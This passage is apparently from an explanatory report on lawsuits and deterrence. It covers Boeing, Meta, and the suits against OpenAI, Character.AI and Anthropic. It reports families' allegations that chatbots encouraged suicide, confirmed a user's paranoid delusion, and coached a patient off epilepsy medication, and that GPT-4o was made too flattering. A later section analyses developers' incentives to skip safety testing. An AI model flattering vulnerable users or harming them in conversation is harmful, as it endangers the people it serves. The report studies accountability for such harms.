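Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Shareholders used a Delaware law to inspect certain company records, then brought a derivative suit against Boeing's board. The records helped them show how little the directors had discussed safety.

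In September 2021 the court allowed the claim against Boeing's directors to proceed. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular schedule for discussing it, and that after the first crash it treated the accident largely as a public relations problem. In November the parties agreed to settle for $237.5m, one of the largest sums ever paid in an oversight case. The directors' insurers paid all of it, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. The money went to Boeing, minus the lawyers' fees, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims against the company.

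The settlement was tiny compared with Boeing's other losses. In January 2020 the company put the cost of the crisis at more than $18bn, mostly because regulators had grounded the aircraft and airlines wanted compensation. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5bn to resolve a criminal charge. Boeing's direct customers were airlines, which could not fly the planes they had bought, so it had much more to fear from them than a polluter has from fishermen, who are not its customers.

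Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62m in pension benefits and shares. He later paid the SEC a $1m penalty to settle charges that he had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. This was the clearest personal payment in the affair, and it did not go to the families of the people killed in the crashes.

Boeing agreed in the settlement to appoint another director with experience in aviation or product safety and to create an ombudsman for employees who raise concerns. It had set up a board committee on aircraft safety in 2019, two years before the settlement, so the lawsuit was not the only reason for the board's new attention to safety. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it in place. That May, the US Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken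 its 2021 agreement by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud.

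## Meta and the suits over children's use of social media

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, resembles a frontier AI developer more closely than a hospital or a carmaker does. It is a very rich technology company controlled by its founder, it trains large AI models, and it has faced lawsuits over the design of software that billions of people use. Since 2022, thousands of plaintiffs have accused Meta and its rivals of making their apps addictive to children. In 2026 juries began to decide these cases, and most US states settled theirs with Meta for up to about $17bn.

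### A chief executive whom shareholders cannot dismiss

At most companies each share carries one vote. Shareholders who are angry about a large settlement can vote out the directors, and new directors can dismiss the chief executive. Meta has two classes of shares. The shares that the public buys carry one vote each, but those held by Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, carry ten. He owns about 13% of the company but controls roughly 60% of the votes, so he decides who sits on the board.

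Dismissal is therefore not a serious threat to Zuckerberg. Directors who wanted to punish him for a settlement would need his consent, because he could replace them. He can still punish the people below him, but he has little reason to dismiss someone for carrying out his own strategy. His voting control would also protect him if he gave up profits to make the apps safer and other shareholders objected.

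However, Zuckerberg bears far more of a payment than a salaried executive would. His 13% share of a $12bn settlement is about $1.6bn. In the earlier example of the $20m safety test, a decision-maker who owned more than 10% of the company gained more from testing than from the launch bonus, so someone with Zuckerberg's stake would run the test. Damages should influence him roughly as they would influence a company acting as a single person. But he also receives 13% of whatever Meta earns from a risky design, so damages will change his mind only if they exceed those earnings. Meta is also worth more than $1 trillion, so a $12bn payment reduces the value of his shares by about 1.2% at most.

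### Suing over design instead of content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. So parents who blamed their daughter's eating disorder on other users' posts about dieting would probably lose. The plaintiffs instead blamed features the companies had built, such as videos that play automatically and feeds that never end.

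Courts grouped the cases so that one judge could handle their common questions. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland took the federal cases, including those brought by school districts and states, and a California state court in Los Angeles took many of the individual ones. The courts then chose a few test cases, called bellwethers, so that both sides could see what juries thought of the evidence before negotiating over the rest.

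The design theory worked only in part. In 2023 Gonzalez Rogers allowed product liability claims over weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 barred claims over the lack of default time limits or night-time blocks, because such limits would make the companies publish less of their users' material. In Los Angeles, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. They had to show that the companies had been careless, so what executives knew became central to the trial, as Jacob and Shapira's theory predicts.

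The state attorneys general relied mainly on consumer protection laws and a federal law on children's privacy. They alleged that Meta knew its features were addictive while assuring the public they were safe, according to The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023). They also claimed that Meta knew more than half of its users under 13 lied about their age when they signed up. These were not tort suits, and a state can win penalties for deception without proving that an app made any particular child ill, which is the hardest thing for an injured teenager to prove in a tort suit.

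### The first verdicts

The first individual case to reach a jury was that of Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child. Meta's lawyers argued that her problems came from a troubled home life. In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had designed their apps negligently and that the negligent design had contributed substantially to her illness, as the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports. It also found that the companies had acted with malice. Kaley won $3m in compensation and $3m in punitive damages. Meta owed 70% of each award, $4.2m in total, and Google owed the remaining $1.8m.

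The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July.

New Mexico sued Meta separately over child safety. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375m, and in August a judge added $567m, according to Common Dreams' *'Historic Day': New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion*.

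The $25bn in that headline comes from another New Mexico case, about privacy. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had obtained the data of as many as 87 million Facebook users through another company's app. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled the state's residents nearly 43.9 million times about matters such as who could see their data. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $219.5bn. In October the judge reduced it to $25bn, or about $12,000 for every person in New Mexico. Meta says it will appeal. Interest builds at 15% a year until Meta pays, according to Mint's *43 million ‘willful violations’*, so each year of delay could add $3.75bn.

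Meta's 2025 revenue was $201bn, as The Journal notes, and its net profit was about $60bn. The table shows how long the company took to bring in each sum.

| Case | Meta owes | Equivalent in 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict for Kaley G.M. | $4.2m | 11 minutes |
| New Mexico, child safety | $942m | Under 2 days |
| Settlement with the states, fixed part | $12bn over ten years | 22 days |
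| Settlement with the states, maximum | $17.1bn over ten years | 31 days |
| New Mexico, privacy | $25bn | 45 days |

New Mexico's lawyers had asked for $35bn to $40bn in the privacy case, arguing that Meta would change its behaviour only if the penalty affected its share price. Immediately after the judge announced a $25bn penalty, the shares were trading 2% higher, according to the Associated Press' *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users* (2026). The largest penalty in the company's history does not seem to have frightened its shareholders, though they may have feared a larger one or expected an appeal court to reduce it. Meta was also about to publish its quarterly results, which may have affected the price.

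The Los Angeles award is trivial by itself, but it matters because it affects what other plaintiffs can demand. In October 2026 Meta settled with two teenagers whose cases formed the second Los Angeles trial, one of them after jury selection had begun (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). That left only Snap, which owns Snapchat, to face the jury. The settlements were confidential, but Bloomberg's unnamed sources put two recent settlements with teenagers at $7m in total (Morris, *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*).

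About 9,800 injury cases are pending against the four largest social media companies, roughly 2,000 of them filed by school districts. If Meta paid $3.5m to each of the other 7,800 plaintiffs, it would owe about $27bn, more than it would pay the states. The total could be far lower, because some plaintiffs will have weak cases and others may not have used Meta's apps much. School districts could win larger sums than individuals.

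### The settlement with the states

The states' own test trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as plaintiffs. Meta settled in the second week. The deal covers 51 attorneys general, including those of the District of Columbia and three territories, but not New Mexico or Florida. Florida's attorney general called the settlement money "a slap on the wrist".

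Meta will pay about $12bn over ten years. It will pay roughly $5bn more if YouTube, TikTok and Snap also settle with the states, pay similar penalties and make similar changes (OPB, *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*, 2026). Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told Texas Public Radio that the sum was "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow" (*Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). Meta made a net profit of around $16bn in the previous quarter.

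Meta's fixed payments under the settlement average $1.2bn a year. Researchers at Harvard estimated that Instagram earned nearly $5bn in advertising revenue from US users under 18 in 2022, so Meta might have found the design profitable even if it had foreseen the settlement. The fixed payments also stay the same however Meta treats teenagers from now on. They can deter companies only by showing what the next case might cost, so controlling Meta's conduct in the meantime depends on the settlement's other terms.

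The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists those terms. By default, users under 18 will get two hours a day on the apps and no access between midnight and 6am, and only a parent can lift either limit. Meta will also silence notifications at night and during school hours, stop showing teenagers how many likes a post has, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must improve how it detects children, offer teenagers a feed that does not use an algorithm to hold their attention, and answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours. Meta has six months, until late February 2027, to change its products, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

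An independent auditor will check that Meta complies with the terms. The auditor will have wide access to the company's information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Because the terms are part of a court judgment, a judge can also punish Meta for breaking them.

Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that injured users could not demand these same time limits and night-time blocks through product liability claims. Engstrom thought that some of the changes would have been hard to achieve through legislation too. A defendant that wants to end a case can agree to terms that no court would have imposed.

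If the three rivals accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour, the night-time block runs from 10pm to 7am, and Meta pays more. Meta still has a reason to want them to accept. If Instagram locks teenagers out after two hours and TikTok doesn't, some of them will move to TikTok. Meta would lose users and advertising, and the teenagers might be no better off. In its announcement of the settlement, Meta (2026) argued that the protections would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them as well. An AI developer that delays a model for safety tests faces the same problem with its competitors.

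### What discovery and testimony made public

The plaintiffs obtained a large collection of internal research through discovery. A court filing that became public in November 2025 described Project Mercury, in which Meta's researchers had asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. Those who did reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the plaintiffs, Meta ended the research and kept the result to itself. Meta replied that the study's method was flawed. Participants' expectations could have influenced how they said they felt, but Meta could have run a better study if it doubted the result.

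In the states' trial, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, testified that the company was obsessed with gaining users and had found in its own studies that young people had harmful experiences far more often than it admitted in public. The states then questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and accused him of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that encourages teenagers to close the app, even though few teenagers used it. Meta settled the next day. Mosseri's testimony was probably not the main reason, because a ten-year agreement with 51 attorneys general takes longer than that to negotiate.

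Zuckerberg testified before the Los Angeles jury in February 2026. Kaley's lawyers asked him about old emails in which he set targets for increasing the time people spent on the apps, and he said the company had since changed its approach. California's rules on punitive damages gave the lawyers a particular reason to question someone so senior.

Zuckerberg's own words hurt Meta more in the New Mexico privacy case. The trial included a video deposition of him, and the judge relied heavily on his internal messages, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*. In one message, he suggested giving users a chance to change their privacy settings "but obviously don't encourage it". Meta's lawyers argued that the state had not proved that the company made misleading statements about privacy. They said Meta should pay no more than $3.4bn and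 that a penalty ten times as large would be unconstitutional.

The judge also found that the investigation Facebook had promised after the Cambridge Analytica scandal was deliberately ineffective, and that senior executives had pressed staff to keep its cost down. If the plaintiffs are right, Meta stopped Project Mercury once the research gave an unwelcome answer, which is the kind of avoidance that Ramakrishnan fears from AI developers. The New Mexico judgment gives companies some reason to investigate properly, because the feeble Cambridge Analytica investigation counted against Meta.

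These revelations have not visibly driven away Meta's paying customers, and its revenue grew by about 22% in 2025. Those customers are advertisers rather than the children who use the apps, and a whistleblower's testimony does not make their advertisements less effective. The British financial companies whose misconduct hurt only outsiders were in a similar position.

### Claims against Zuckerberg personally

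About two dozen of the federal suits also named Zuckerberg as a defendant and accused him of hiding the apps' dangers. In April 2024 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he had no personal duty to disclose them to users. The plaintiffs then argued that he was liable as an officer who had taken part in the company's concealment. That November she dismissed those claims too, because running the company was not enough to make him liable and the plaintiffs had not alleged in enough detail what he personally did. Meta remained a defendant, so the plaintiffs could still recover money from the company.

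Meta's shareholders got further with a derivative suit in Delaware. Pension funds with small holdings accused the directors of ignoring a 2012 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Facebook had paid the FTC a $5bn penalty in 2019 over the Cambridge Analytica affair, and the funds wanted Zuckerberg and the other defendants to repay the company's losses. They also accused Zuckerberg of selling shares while he knew how serious the privacy violations were.

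The trial began in July 2025, and the parties settled on its second day. The settlement spared Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, the company's former chief operating officer, from testifying the following week. The Greek news site LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta*, citing the Financial Times, reports that settlement talks had gone on for months and that the directors' and officers' insurance was expected to cover the cost. The settlement was for $190m, according to later court papers. As with Boeing, the insurers' money went to the company.

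Shareholders in other suits have accused Meta's board of agreeing to settlements that protected Zuckerberg personally. If they are right, Meta paid to protect its chief executive in the same way that some hospitals pay to protect their surgeons. LiFO also reports that Meta was considering moving its legal home to a state friendlier to founders, such as Nevada. A founder with most of the votes can influence which state's law governs his duties to the other shareholders.

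### What made Meta change its apps

Meta denies that it designed its platforms to addict young people. It says it has built safety tools for more than a decade and that the settlement extends this work. It did introduce several protections before any court ordered it to.

| Date | Change at Meta | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Instagram makes new accounts private by default for users under 16 | A British code on children's data takes full effect in September |
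| December 2021 | Instagram introduces "Take a Break" | Whistleblower Frances Haugen has leaked internal research; Mosseri testifies to the Senate the next day |
| March 2022 | Instagram gives US parents supervision tools | Senators have just introduced a children's online safety bill; the first private suits have begun |
| January 2024 | Meta hides more harmful content from teenagers | The states sued in October; Zuckerberg testifies to the Senate at the end of the month |
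| September 2024 | Instagram introduces Teen Accounts, with quieter nights and settings that users under 16 need a parent to relax | A House committee considers the safety bill the next day; thousands of suits are pending |
| October 2025 | Teen Accounts limit content to roughly what a PG-13 film would show | The first jury trial is approaching; Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s starts in December |
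| August 2026 | Meta agrees to the two-hour limit, the night-time block and an auditor | The states' trial is under way |

Lawsuits cannot easily explain the 2021 changes, because the large wave of suits over addictive design began in 2022. The British code more likely explains the private accounts, and the Haugen leak and the Senate hearing more likely explain "Take a Break". Meta may have planned some of these changes long before it announced them, but even then the pressure seems to have influenced at least the timing.

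The causes of the changes from 2022 to 2025 are harder to separate. Meta was facing private suits, state suits, bills in Congress and newspaper stories, and several of these drew on the same leaked research. Two announcements came shortly before congressional events, which suggests that Meta had politicians in mind. A company preparing for trial also has a reason to show a jury that it protects children. Nobody can measure how much each pressure contributed without a similar company that faced the hearings but not the suits.

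The 2026 settlement is much easier to attribute, since Meta accepted a binding two-hour limit to end the states' case. It had previously relied mostly on reminders that teenagers could dismiss and settings that older teenagers could change themselves. But Haugen did much to bring about the case. A group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, two months after newspapers published her documents, and sued two years later. The private suits may also have helped, because the Los Angeles verdict, five months before the settlement, showed Meta that a jury could find its design malicious.

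Damages for injured people therefore explain less of Meta's changes than the size of the litigation suggests. The states won the time limits and the auditor under consumer protection and privacy laws, using evidence from whistleblowers and discovery. Attorneys general also had a reason, which individual plaintiffs lacked, to bargain for changes to the product. Kaley, for example, was 20 when she won her case, so a bedtime block for children would not have helped her.

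## Lawsuits against OpenAI, Character.AI and Anthropic

Some of the lawyers who sued Meta over addictive apps also brought the first suits over chatbots. They similarly argue that the company designed its software to keep people talking and released it without making it safe. But many of the new suits also name the chief executive as a defendant, and some accuse him of making the dangerous decision himself.

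### The case against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She also sued Google, which had rehired both founders two months earlier in a deal worth about $2.7bn.

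In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains. At that stage, the judge also declined to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. A judge deciding whether a suit can continue assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app caused Sewell's death.

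In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much Google paid or whether the founders paid anything. No appeal court reviewed the 2025 ruling, and other judges can disagree with it. By the time of the settlement, Shazeer had become a technical leader of Gemini, Google's main AI model, so the suit did no visible damage to his career.

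### Families' suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. According to Ramakrishnan's summary, their complaint also alleges that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by one day. It alleges that this cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and that Altman "personally overruled" staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour.

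OpenAI denies that it was careless. It said in its formal answer that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before launch, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also blamed Adam's own "misuse" of ChatGPT, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports. The two accounts of the testing are partly compatible, because a model can pass a company's tests in a week even if the company had planned to spend months on them. A jury would have to decide whether a week was reasonable and whether longer testing would have saved Adam.

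In early 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one judge could manage them. The lawyers' request for coordination described eight of the cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In four of the eight, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke California's criminal ban on deliberately helping or encouraging suicide.

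Another case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that both suits could continue because their claims differed enough, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

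OpenAI now faces dozens of such suits. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan for coming off her medication before she died in February 2026. OpenAI's published rulebook for its models includes a ban on reproducing copyrighted text that users cannot override, but its guidance on medical advice is weaker. The family argues that this contrast proves OpenAI knew how to build a firm safeguard, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

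Victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued OpenAI, because the accused man had consulted ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 it also argued that ChatGPT is not a product, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

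### Nine states sue

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its suit also names Altman and alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings, according to McLaughlin's *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (2026). Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation in April.

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits, each in its own courts. The states share lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite whistleblowers who said the company rushed from one release to the next without enough testing, and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing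 power on safety research. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it has built strong protections for young users and will keep improving them.

The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want the profits that OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Beyond chatbots, they want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). A judge may doubt that a consumer protection law allows such a broad limit on a company's research, but OpenAI could still accept some limits in a settlement, as Meta did.

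### When Altman could be personally liable

An officer can owe damages for a company's tort if she took part in it herself, for example by ordering it, but not merely because she runs the company. In a leading California case from 1986, *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association*, a woman had put up outdoor lights at her flat because of burglaries nearby. The directors of the owners' association told her to stop using them, and an intruder attacked her the first night they were off. The state's Supreme Court let her sue the directors personally because they had allegedly known of the danger and made the decision themselves.

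If the Raines can prove that Altman overruled his safety staff, they will have shown the kind of personal involvement that was missing from the claims against Mark Zuckerberg, which a judge dismissed. If they can prove only that someone at OpenAI shortened the tests, their claim against Altman will probably fail, but their claim against the company could still succeed.

Suing Altman helps the Raines even though OpenAI has more than enough money to pay any damages they could win. Courts often excuse senior executives from depositions when junior staff can supply the same information, but a defendant accused of making the decision himself has a weak case for being excused. Evidence about Altman also helps the Raines meet California's test for punitive damages against OpenAI. And OpenAI may pay more to settle if its chief executive would otherwise have to testify.

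Chatbot suits now commonly name executives, but not all suits against AI developers do. Mathias Habib's parents named Altman as a defendant when they sued in October 2026, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). By contrast, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a November suit over break-ins by AI agents, names only companies and seeks no damages.

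If Altman lost, OpenAI would probably pay the damages. Delaware law would allow this if he had acted in good faith, and California law generally requires employers to cover losses employees incur in doing their jobs. Directors' insurance would help less than in a shareholders' suit, because the policies usually exclude claims for bodily injury. The money would have to come from OpenAI's other insurance or its own funds.

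Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. If that is still true, he has no shares that could fall in value after an award against the company, so he would lose even less than the executive with 0.5% in the earlier example. He would be most likely to pay personally if a jury ordered punitive damages against him by name. California prohibits insurance for punitive damages, and conduct bad enough to justify them might not count as good faith. But OpenAI could avoid such a judgment by settling first.

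### Scrutiny of people or of the product

Choi (2024) argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that product liability lets AI engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. In a product liability case, the court asks whether the product was defective, as though the defect could exist independently of the people who made the product. In a negligence case, the court asks whether people were careful enough in designing, testing and maintaining the system. Choi thinks this is the right question for AI, partly because teams of people keep adjusting a model after its release.

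Choi acknowledges that most product liability law now also depends on what was reasonable, so product liability and negligence suits can use the same evidence. The families suing OpenAI have brought both kinds of claim. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product. If it wins that argument, the families will have to rely more on negligence, as Kaley G.M. did against Meta, and their lawyers will need to find out who shortened the tests and why. That could increase the pressure on OpenAI's executives.

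Closer scrutiny of individual developers would not necessarily make them pay damages. Choi expects employers to insure against negligence claims and defend their staff. He also considers treating AI developers as professionals, like doctors, whom courts judge by the accepted practices of their field. But the Texas records show that doctors, who are often sued by name, almost never pay damages themselves.

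### Anthropic's copyright settlement

The largest known lawsuit settlement by an AI developer concerned pirated books, not injuries. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for downloading them to train its models. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training a model on books was lawful but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. That September it agreed to pay $1.5bn, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

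Anthropic had just announced that its revenue was running at more than $5bn a year, so the $1.5bn settlement equalled at most 30% of a year's revenue. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing an unnamed source, that the annual rate had passed $65bn. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1.5bn in less than nine days.

The comparison shows how quickly a fixed sum can become small for a fast-growing company. But the settlement may still have strained Anthropic's finances in 2025, when it was losing money and could not spend revenue it had yet to earn. Whether the payment deters piracy depends on how much money and time piracy saves, which the comparison leaves out. Buying seven million books at $20 each would have cost $140m, less than a tenth of the settlement. But buying and scanning them would also have taken time, and a company racing its rivals might value a few months' lead at more than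 $1.5bn.

Anthropic started buying and scanning printed books in early 2024, before the authors sued, so the suit does not explain that change.

In his ruling, Alsup identified Ben Mann, a co-founder, as the person who downloaded millions of the books, and quoted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, on avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". Neither man was a defendant, so the settlement cost them money only through their shares. But in January 2026 music publishers, who had learned of the downloads from the authors' case, sued Anthropic over other pirated works and named both men as defendants. The publishers' claims are unproven, but their suit shows how evidence from a case against a company can lead to a case against its executives.

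### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a charity. He later sued OpenAI, Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, for turning it into a profit-making business. He dropped his fraud claims just before the trial in April 2026 but continued with claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He sought $150bn for OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Reuters' *Musk Fraud Claims Against OpenAI Out, Trial Still on* (2026).

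On 18 May a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that the judge accepted the verdict and Musk said he would appeal. The defendants therefore owed nothing, and the jury did not have to decide whether they had betrayed OpenAI's purpose.

By then the suit had made much private material public. In his diary in 2017, Brockman wondered what would make him a billionaire and wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk. OpenAI complained that Musk had taken the entries out of context. In a deposition, Ilya Sutskever, the company's former chief scientist, discussed a memo he wrote for the board in 2023, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

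Most people would pay a lot to keep their diaries and their colleagues' complaints about them out of the newspapers. But Altman kept his job after the disclosures, and in October OpenAI was still preparing to sell shares to the public. The disclosures also had little to do with safety testing, and they punished people for keeping candid records. Few injured families could afford a lawsuit on this scale, though lawyers in the coordinated cases can share the cost of discovery.

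### Safety changes at OpenAI and Character.AI

Both companies introduced protections before any jury had ordered them to pay for a death.

| Date | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces safety changes for users under 18 | The week Garcia sued |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for under-18s | Days after two Texas families sued |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o too flattering | Four months before the Raine suit, after users complained |
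| August 2025 | ChatGPT begins reminding users to take breaks | Three weeks before the Raine suit |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | Five weeks after the Raine suit; Congress and the FTC were also examining chatbots |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | 13 months after Garcia sued; senators had just proposed banning AI companions for minors |
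| January 2026 | ChatGPT begins estimating users' ages | Five months after the Raine suit |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Around the time the California cases were joined |

The parental controls are the change most closely connected to a lawsuit, because OpenAI promised them on the day the Raines sued. OpenAI could hardly have planned them in a day, but the suit and its news coverage probably affected when it announced them. Later changes had more possible causes. In December 2025, for example, 42 attorneys general demanded better safeguards from OpenAI, Character.AI and other companies, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

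Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors was the most drastic change. The company announced it two months before the settlement, while still fighting Garcia's suit, so an award cannot explain it. The prospect of more suits may explain it, but the company may also have hoped to prevent the senators' bill from passing. It was also not giving up most of its business, since it said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its users.

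OpenAI wanted to replace GPT-4o before the Raines sued, so the lawsuits don't fully explain the model's removal. It first tried to retire GPT-4o in early August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, some of them as though they had lost a friend, and OpenAI restored the model within days. When it withdrew GPT-4o in February, it said that very few people still chose it. Liability may have made the company more willing to face a second round of protests.

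The protests also show a weakness in reputational deterrence, because some ChatGPT customers demanded the return of the model that grieving families call defective. The flattery that may have harmed vulnerable users was part of what other users liked about it. When customers like a feature that harms others, their reaction will not deter the company the way a lawsuit could.

### Could liability discourage testing?

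Liability may also make AI more dangerous by discouraging developers from looking for its risks. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner made this argument about toxic chemicals in 1997. Someone who blames a chemical for her cancer has to prove that it can cause cancer, and the manufacturer is often best placed to do the research. If the manufacturer never does it, she may lose for lack of evidence.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model has a flaw that would cause $200m of harm. A $5m test would reveal the flaw, and fixing it would cost $100m. Testing the model and fixing any flaw it finds would cost the developer $55m on average and prevent $100m of expected harm. But if victims would have only a 20% chance of winning without the test results, a developer that skips the test expects to pay $20m in damages, which is $35m less than it would expect to spend on testing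 and fixing.

Arlen and Kraakman described a related problem, which is that a company can end up paying more in fines because it monitors its own staff. Suppose employees commit ten offences a year and the authorities discover two. Monitoring prevents four offences, but the company's records help the authorities discover three of the remaining six. The company then pays 50% more in fines, even though its employees commit fewer offences.

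Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be especially severe in AI, because regulators put little pressure on developers to test, and society depends on developers to discover risks that few others have the expertise or access to study. A record of testing can also support punitive damages by showing that the company knew of the danger.

Because victims must prove causation, a company can even benefit from a riskier release. If it runs a model on its own servers, it can keep logs that connect the model to a cyberattack, but if it lets anyone download the model, victims may never be able to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury may find the riskier release careless; strict liability does not offset it.

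The Wan family's suit shows how a company's openness can help plaintiffs, because their lawyers built an argument from a rulebook that OpenAI had chosen to publish. But the suits have not stopped OpenAI from disclosing uncomfortable facts. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, it published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had something to gain from this disclosure, since it also released evidence that its newer model handled such conversations better. People outside the company cannot know how many tests it decided not to run.

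### Making ignorance more expensive

A developer can also defend itself in court by using its tests as evidence that it took reasonable care, as OpenAI did in the Raine case. Ramakrishnan found no suit over a model's dangerous behaviour in which the developer had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Each developer instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, which a company that had done no testing would struggle to claim. This defence works best when the tests found no danger or the company fixed the dangers they found.

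Another remedy is to penalise developers that don't look for harms. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could order extra damages when a developer injures someone, if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or had not hired independent experts to investigate such risks. Arlen and Kraakman instead proposed lower penalties for companies that monitor themselves and report what they find. In the ten-offence example, the company would pay less in total fines than before if monitoring cut each fine by more than a third.

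The drawback of extra damages is that a plaintiff has to win to collect them. In the example of the untested model, victims have a 20% chance of winning, so testing would be cheaper than not testing only if the award exceeded $550m, nearly three times the harm. Improving the victims' chance of winning would be more direct. With ordinary damages of $200m, the developer would test once that chance rose above 55%.

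### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

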